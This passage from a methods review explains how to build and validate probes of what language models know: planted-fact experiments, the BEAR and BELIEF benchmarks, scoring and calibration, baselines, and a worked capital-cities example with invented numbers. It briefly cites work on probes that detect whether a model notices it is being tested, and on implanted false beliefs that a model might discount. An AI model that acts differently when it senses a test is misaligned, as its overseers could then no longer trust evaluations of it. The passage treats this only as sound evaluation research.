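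The classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.99 at every model size from step 1,000 onward. The output margin's AUC rose more slowly, from 0.52 to 0.91 over the whole of training for the largest model. Adding the classifier's direction had no clear effect on the margin in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, compared with adding random directions of the same length. It lowered the margin in four of the others, all early in training, and raised it in one. About two such results would be expected by chance in 48 tests, so these five are weak evidence of an effect.

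The pushes were not obviously too small. In the fully trained 12B model, hidden states typically extended about 2.2 units along the classifier's direction, and Xun's standard push was 1 unit. Stronger pushes didn't help. But the model's output did come to contain the answer, so the model must have computed it in some way that the push didn't affect. Xun treats the result as evidence against assuming that a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering, and leaves open whether changes in several places would work. The tasks were narrow contrasts between answer formats, which may be why a classifier could solve them so early in training. Repeating the experiment on two OLMo 2 models produced a weaker version of the same pattern.

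### Synthetic biographies

These interventions cannot show whether a probe has correctly identified the facts a model learned, because researchers rarely know what was in a model's training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. They gave each person a unique name and randomly chose a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. The employer determined a sixth fact, the city where the person worked. They then wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger's biography, for example, opens with her date of birth, October 2, 1996, followed by a sentence about her childhood in Princeton.

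They trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on these biographies. They then trained them further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The models could learn how to answer such questions from this further training, but they could know the answers for the test group only from the biographies.

| Training text | Result on questions about the other people |
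|---|---|
| One biography each, questions afterwards | As low as 0%, although the model had memorised the text |
| Varied biographies, questions afterwards | Much higher |
| One template biography each, mixed with questions from the start | 86.6% |
| One biography each by a Llama model, mixed with questions from the start | 77.7% |

Models that had seen each biography in only one form still failed to answer questions about it when they were larger, trained for longer or given different settings for the further training. Rewriting the biographies, shuffling their sentences or replacing "she" with the person's full name helped. This differs from the paraphrase failures of ordinary models, because these models could recite the facts in their original wording but failed to answer questions about them even after training on thousands of similar questions.

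Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear classifiers to find where a language model stored facts. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could read the person's facts from the hidden states at the name. When it had been trained on only one biography per person, they could not, because the model had tied the facts to other words in the biography as well as to the name. For example, a model that has always seen "Princeton" after "October 2, 1996" can learn to predict the city partly from the date. A question contains only the name, so the model can't use the date to answer it.

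A prompt that repeated the start of the biography would find these memorised facts, but a question or a classifier on the name would miss them. Two prompt probes can therefore give opposite results for the same fact, and both results can be accurate about what the model can do. This also limits the argument that a better question might always bring out more facts, since a model may store some of them in a form that no question can retrieve.

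BERT-like models failed to answer such questions even after training on varied biographies, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as a day, month and year. LAMA would not have revealed this weakness, because all its answers are single tokens.

### Facts injected during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, planted facts under more realistic conditions. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on their usual data, but inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. For some models, they inserted the same passage ten times, once every 100 training steps. For others, they inserted ten paraphrases of it, or inserted it only once.

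They tested the models with 1,800 incomplete sentences. Some repeated a sentence from the passage exactly, some paraphrased one, and some required combining several of its sentences. They tracked the log probability of the missing phrase instead of marking answers right or wrong.

The probability rose right after each exposure and then began to fall. It rose most for exact sentences, less for paraphrases and least for combinations of facts. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrased ones, but the models usually forgot those gains faster, so both groups ended up at a similar level. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by the share of the gain that remained:

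retained share = (log probability now − log probability before) / (highest log probability − log probability before)

If the log probability was −8 before the passage, −5 at its highest and −7 later, the retained share is (−7 + 8)/(−5 + 8), or one third. The phrase is still more likely than before the model saw the passage, but its probability is only about 0.1%. LAMA would count such a fact as unknown unless every other answer was even less likely. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model produces a fact only after many of these small gains add up, and that it may never do so if the fact appears too rarely in training.

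### What planted facts can validate

Planted facts allow a tester to measure a probe's errors directly. Suppose a tester invents 1,000 people, teaches a model the birthplaces of 500 chosen at random, and withholds the rest. If the probe classifies 400 of the taught birthplaces and 25 of the withheld ones as known, its false positive rate is 25 out of 500, or 5%. The model may never have learned the 100 taught birthplaces that the probe missed, or it may have forgotten them, as in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The probe's false negative rate is therefore at most about 20%. Testing the missed facts with the exact training sentences would show how many the model had memorised.

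Assigning birthplaces at random also removes the clues that make natural facts easy to guess. Neither a person's name nor a preference for common cities reveals the answer, so a classifier that sees only the text should do no better than chance on new people. But planting facts doesn't separate truth from familiarity, because the true birthplace is also the one the model has seen next to the name.

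A classifier may also detect how a fact got into the model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether classifiers could distinguish false facts implanted in a model from ordinary facts. If all the implanted facts are false, a classifier can succeed by picking up traces of the synthetic training text, so the researchers also implanted true facts and included both kinds in the classifier's training data. They tested classifiers without this safeguard too, because a capable model might itself detect that a fact seems to come from synthetic text and treat it as less reliable.

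A probe that works on planted facts may fail on a large model trained on natural text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had at most about 700 million parameters and were trained only on biographies and questions, in which every person appeared equally often. In natural text, famous facts appear in many wordings and obscure ones in few, so a probe's error rate on evenly repeated facts may not hold for either kind. Allen-Zhu and Li note that other researchers have confirmed their results on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters, so size may not be the main difference.

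The rest of the training text also affects which questions a model can answer. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several versions of the biography for only some people, the model also became much better at answering questions about the others, whose biographies appeared in a single form. Text from the internet describes many people in many wordings, so a model trained on it may be able to answer questions about a person described there only once. Chang and colleagues' method keeps the natural text, but it requires a partly trained copy of the model and its original training data, which most developers don't release.

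## How to build a knowledge probe

A researcher building a new probe can avoid most of the errors described so far by following steps in a fixed order, each of which guards against a particular false conclusion. Several recent benchmarks use parts of this procedure.

### Choosing the claim and the facts

The researcher first has to decide which of the four claims about knowledge the probe will test: production, decodability, use or stability. Otherwise, it is easy to find that a fact is decodable and then report that the model uses it.

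The next step is to choose facts that are hard to guess, because otherwise the researcher may count guesses as knowledge. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) built *BEAR*, a benchmark of 7,731 facts, with this in mind. They started with the 234 relations in an earlier dataset and removed most of them. They dropped relations whose answers change over time, such as where a person lives, because these favour models trained on text from the right years. They also dropped relations for which Wikidata often lists only some of the right answers, because a correct answer could be marked wrong. They then removed subjects whose names resemble the answer and balanced the rest so that every answer within a relation is right equally often. Random guessing scores 4.7%, and always giving the same answer does no better.

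The fame of the subjects also affects the score. BEAR leaves out people and things whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, so a high score doesn't show that a model knows obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues found that, without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of the facts it had encoded from the most viewed fifth of pages, but only 63% of those from the least viewed fifth.

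### Writing many wordings

A researcher who tests a fact with only one wording may conclude that the model doesn't know it, when the wording just doesn't suit the model. The BEAR probe has three templates for each relation. When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of X is Y" with "Y has its governmental seat in X", BERT-base's accuracy on that relation fell by about 80%, but the Llama 2 models' accuracy did not fall. BERT-base's overall score varied by only 0.4 points between templates, so a stable overall score can hide a large change in one relation.

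Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, used far more wordings. They wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and had people check the results. This gave them 4,100 templates and, with alternative names for the subjects, about 6.5 million prompts. Their benchmark, BELIEF, repeatedly draws prompts at random and reports average accuracy, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, and paraphrase consistency. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, first with an instruction alone and then with four example facts in the same wording as the question.

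| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 33.9% | 66.2% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 26.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Paraphrase consistency | 12.7% | 41.6% |
| Best template for each relation | 65.8% | 72.0% |
| Any template succeeds | 81.5% | 81.3% |

The examples nearly doubled average accuracy but left the bottom row unchanged, so they seem to have made the model's answers more reliable without bringing out many new facts. Zhao and colleagues treat the bottom row as an approximate upper limit on what the model has stored, but with so many templates for each fact, it includes many lucky guesses, as Jiang and colleagues' oracle score did.

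Using many wordings also reduces the effect of any single prompt's bias. For the relation "instance of", Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text and measured the probability of the answer "science". The probability was 53% for the template "Y contains X as one of its elements" but averaged 8% over all the templates.

### Scoring the answers

The scoring rule can make a known fact look missing. LAMA accepts only answers that are a single token, but RoBERTa splits the names of 88% of the member countries of the United Nations into several tokens. BEAR avoids this problem by writing out a full sentence for each possible answer and adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

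score = log P(first token) + log P(second token | first token) + …

The sentence with the highest score is the model's answer. Models like BERT can take the same test as models like GPT-2, because their scores come from hiding the tokens in turn and predicting each from the words around it. On this test, Llama 2 13B scored 66.9%, Mistral 7B 65.4%, BERT-base 18.4% and the smallest GPT-2 13.5%.

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens lowered accuracy, though it may seem fairer to long answers. If a model splits "souvenir" into three pieces, the last piece is almost certain given the first two, which raises the average for a reason unrelated to the fact.

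Researchers who report a model's confidence also need to check that it is a reliable guide to the model's accuracy. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) does this for 21 left-to-right and 8 masked models, using BEAR's facts and two extra wordings per relation. It applies softmax to the scores of the possible answers and takes the highest result as the model's confidence. In an example from BEAR, the scores for the capital of Uganda are −6.2 for Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. Softmax turns these into 65%, 26%, 7% and 2%, so the confidence is 65%.

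Most models were overconfident by this measure. The best correction combined the five wordings:

confidence = (sum of the confidences for the wordings that gave the chosen answer) / 5

If three wordings give Kampala with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two give Entebbe, the combined confidence in Kampala is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4)/5 = 0.42. Combining confidences this way reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15 to 2 percentage points for OPT-6.7B and from 45 to 22 for BERT-base. Part of the improvement may come from Kissling and colleagues taking the final answer from the wording with the lowest confidence.

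The number of options also matters. Small left-to-right models looked much more overconfident with a few options than with many. For most other models, the gap between confidence and accuracy stopped changing at 15 to 20 options. A test with four options can therefore be misleading about how well a model's confidence tracks its knowledge.

### Splitting the data for a classifier

The researcher must put all sentences about a person in the same data split, or they may credit the language model with facts that the classifier learned from its labels. To claim that the classifier detects truth in general, the researcher must also test it on relations and templates that were absent from training.

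The new templates should include different kinds of prompt as well as rewordings. Poulis and colleagues found that differently worded instructions produced similar truth directions, but that classifiers trained on statements without an instruction were unreliable when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a dataset of 1.15 million true and false statements that holds out whole relations. Each false statement replaces the answer in a true one with the right answer for another subject. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" becomes "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". They dropped facts whose subject and answer share a word, but some answers could still be guessed from spelling. A classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.85 on people's given names. The dataset also has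 only one template per relation, so it can't show whether a classifier still works when the statements are reworded.

Too few labels can produce another false conclusion, that a model's hidden states contain little information about truth. Wu and Wei define a classifier's error as 1 − AUC and found that it follows a simple curve:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × *D*₀ / (*D* + *D*₀)

Here *D* is the number of labels, the floor is the error that remains with unlimited labels, and *D*₀ is the number of labels that brings the error halfway from chance to the floor. For a classifier that reads every layer, *D*₀ was 8,200 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 for the largest (72 billion). With a million labels, the AUC was 0.82 for the small model and 0.94 for the large one. With 2,000 labels, the formula gives 0.56 and about 0.9, so a researcher with only that many labels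 would greatly overestimate the difference between the models.

### Running the baselines

| Baseline | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | The model recalls facts, when it only favours common answers |
| Remove the subject from the prompt | The subject determined the answer, when the prompt did |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | The hidden states reveal the truth, when the wording does |
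| Repeat the probe on an untrained model | The model stored the facts, when the probe learned them |
| Measure the output margin | The model knows more than its output shows, when only its threshold is wrong |

If the probe classifies statements as true or false, Haller and colleagues' P(True) can serve as the output baseline, preferably with several wordings and meaningful labels such as YES and NO.

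The text-only baseline should be strong. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, tried to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would correctly judge a true statement from a knowledge base. They trained linear classifiers on Llama's hidden states and on vectors from embedding models, which are separate models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. On one set of facts, the AUC was 0.61 with Llama's hidden states and 0.81 with the best embedding model. On another, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.69. A researcher who had tried only the hidden states might have concluded that Llama had special access to its own knowledge.

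### Separating truth from its rivals

The data for a classifier must include cases where truth doesn't match familiarity, likelihood or compliance with instructions. Otherwise the researcher may mistake one of these properties for truth. Ying and colleagues trained a classifier on lies told when the prompt called for dishonesty. It was almost perfect on similar examples, but its AUC on ordinary types of statement was about 0.28, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

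A model may also answer a prompt probe correctly because it associates two names, without knowing how they are related. Youssef and colleagues describe a method that compares the probability of the right answer under the correct relation and under a wrong one. If "Kampala" is just as likely after "The second-largest city in Uganda is" as after "The capital of Uganda is", the model may only associate the city with the country.

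To claim that the model uses the information, the researcher also has to alter the hidden states and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Without this test, the researcher should claim only that the information can be decoded from the hidden states.

### How many prompts are needed

The researcher should report the spread of scores across prompts as well as the average, because one prompt can make the wrong model look better. The clearest evidence comes from *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), which examined probes for whether a model detects that it is being tested. The study did not test knowledge of facts, but its lesson about measurement applies to any probe that depends on a choice of prompt.

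These probes compare a model's average hidden state on prompts that announce a test with its average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference is a direction, and the score measures how well it separates other examples. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and scored four Qwen2.5 models with each pair, keeping the rest of the text identical. Larger models scored higher with some pairs (a correlation of up to 0.94 between score and size) and lower with others (down to −0.99), so a researcher who used only one pair could have reported either trend.

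Noël measured the problem with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that is due to the model. It leaves out anything that raises or lowers all models' scores equally, since this doesn't affect comparisons between them. For *k* prompts and *n* sets of test items,

reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(prompt)/*k* + *V*(item)/*n* + *V*(rest)/(*kn*)]

*V*(model) is the variance between models. *V*(prompt) measures how much the effect of a prompt differs from one model to another, *V*(item) does the same for test items, and *V*(rest) is the remaining variation.

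Suppose these variances are 4, 6, 0.2 and 1.8. With one prompt and one set of items, reliability is 4/12, or 0.33. Adding unlimited items removes the last two terms but not the 6, so reliability rises only to 4/10, or 0.40. Using ten prompts with the original items raises it to 4/(4 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.18), or 0.80, a common standard for reliable measurement.

In Noël's data, reliability was only 0.018 with one pair of prompts. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541, so no number of prompts would reach 0.80 with the original items. If the models differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine pairs would be enough. Noël got a similar figure of ten pairs from measurements on the OLMo 2 family, but treating the two kinds of prompt as separate choices raised the requirement to 56 prompts that announce a test. These estimates are rough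 because the main one rests on only four models.

Nine or ten prompts is therefore a reasonable starting point for a knowledge probe, but the right number depends on how far apart the models are. In BEAR, scores ranged from 11% to 67%, and the spread between templates was about one point. Three templates are enough to show that Llama 2 7B (62.4%) knows more of these facts than GPT-2, but they may not be enough to rank it against Gemma 7B (63.7%). A researcher can estimate the variances in a small pilot and then use the formula to choose the number of prompts.

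Adding more prompts won't fix a flawed test set. In Noël's study, a classifier given only word counts separated the test items with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built from shuffled labels, which should carry no information about testing, reached 70 to 116% of the published scores.

### A probe of capital cities

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "The capital of X is" for 200 countries and territories and accepts only the spelling in the answer key. The model gets 164 right. A linear classifier also separates true statements about capitals from false ones with an AUC of 0.97. The researcher concludes that the model knows 82% of capitals and relies on an internal representation of truth to produce them. The numbers are invented, but the procedure calls for each check.

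| Check on the prompt probe | Result | Conclusion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Accept other spellings | 170 of 200 | The model produces 85% of capitals with this prompt |
| Remove revealing names, such as Mexico City | 150 of 180 | It produces 83% of the capitals that the name doesn't reveal |
| Remove the country from the prompt | 1 of 180 | The country's name matters to the answer |
| Require eight of ten wordings to succeed | 126 of 180 | It produces 70% of capitals reliably |
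| Look only at countries whose largest city is not the capital | 14 of 40 | It reliably tells the capital from the largest city in 14 countries |

The last check changes the conclusion most. The model is reliable for 112 of the 140 countries whose capital is also their largest city, but for only 14 of the other 40. For 20 of the 26 countries in that group where it fails, it usually names the largest city. A model that had learned only which city is most closely associated with each country would make the same mistake and still do well on the first 140 countries. The researcher can say that the model reliably produces the right city for 126 countries, but for most of them the test doesn't show that it knows the city is the capital.

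The researcher made false statements for the classifier by pairing each country with another country's capital. To keep the training and test data separate, the countries have to be divided into groups that swap capitals only among themselves, and each group has to go entirely into either the training data or the test data.

| Check on the classifier | Result | Conclusion that remains |
|---|---|---|
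| Hold out whole countries | AUC 0.91 | Truth is decodable for new countries |
| Use new wordings | AUC 0.86 | This holds for other wordings too |
| Use false answers from the same country | AUC 0.70 | Most of the earlier success came from matching cities to countries |
| Train on the text alone | AUC 0.58 | Some of the remaining success may come from the text |
| Use an untrained model | AUC 0.52 | Training on text gave the model most of the information |
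| Measure the output margin | AUC 0.69 | There is no clear sign of hidden knowledge |
| Test on currencies | AUC 0.56 | There is little sign of a general truth direction |
| Remove the direction | 9% of answers change, against 8% for random directions | There is no evidence that the model uses this direction |

The scores from the fourth row on use the harder false answers, except for currencies and the removal test. The classifier's AUC is 0.70, but it ranges from 0.62 to 0.77 across ten wordings, so another model that scores 0.73 with one wording isn't clearly better. The researcher has to drop the claim about an internal representation of truth and report only that the hidden states distinguish capitals from other cities moderately well, about as well as the output does.

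### Costs and models that reveal only their outputs

Most of these checks take planning but not much computing power. Noël's main experiments covered ten models and took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Scoring every possible answer takes more computation. BEAR requires scoring roughly 600,000 sentences per model with all three templates, and models like BERT have to process each sentence many times. BELIEF takes even more computation, so Zhao and colleagues used only five templates per relation for models with more than 8 billion parameters.

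For many commercial models, researchers can see only the text of the answers. They can still test whether the model produces a fact, whether the answer is stable, whether the model recognises the right option and whether reasoning helps. They can't test whether a fact can be decoded from the model's hidden states or whether the model uses a particular direction in them.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling can estimate them. Zhao and colleagues generated 100 answers to a prompt and used the share that matched the model's most likely answer as the model's confidence. Calderon and colleagues generated eight answers per question and counted a question as answered if more than half of the gradable ones were right. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight samples and 5 with 100. Eight samples are therefore enough to separate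 facts that a model nearly always recalls from those it nearly always misses, but not to measure its confidence precisely.

Calderon and colleagues' benchmark has ten questions for each fact, some of which ask for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the models did at least about as well in reverse, so a researcher who used only open questions in one direction could wrongly conclude that a fact was missing. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. Testing a leading model on the full benchmark costs about $500, or less without the multiple-choice questions or with fewer samples.

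Researchers can also predict which facts a closed model knows without asking about each one. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings of facts that GPT-4o had already judged, then used them to predict its performance on other facts. The best embedding model reached an AUC of 0.82 on one set of facts but only 0.65 on another. Such predictions can help researchers choose which facts to test, but they don't replace the model's own answers.
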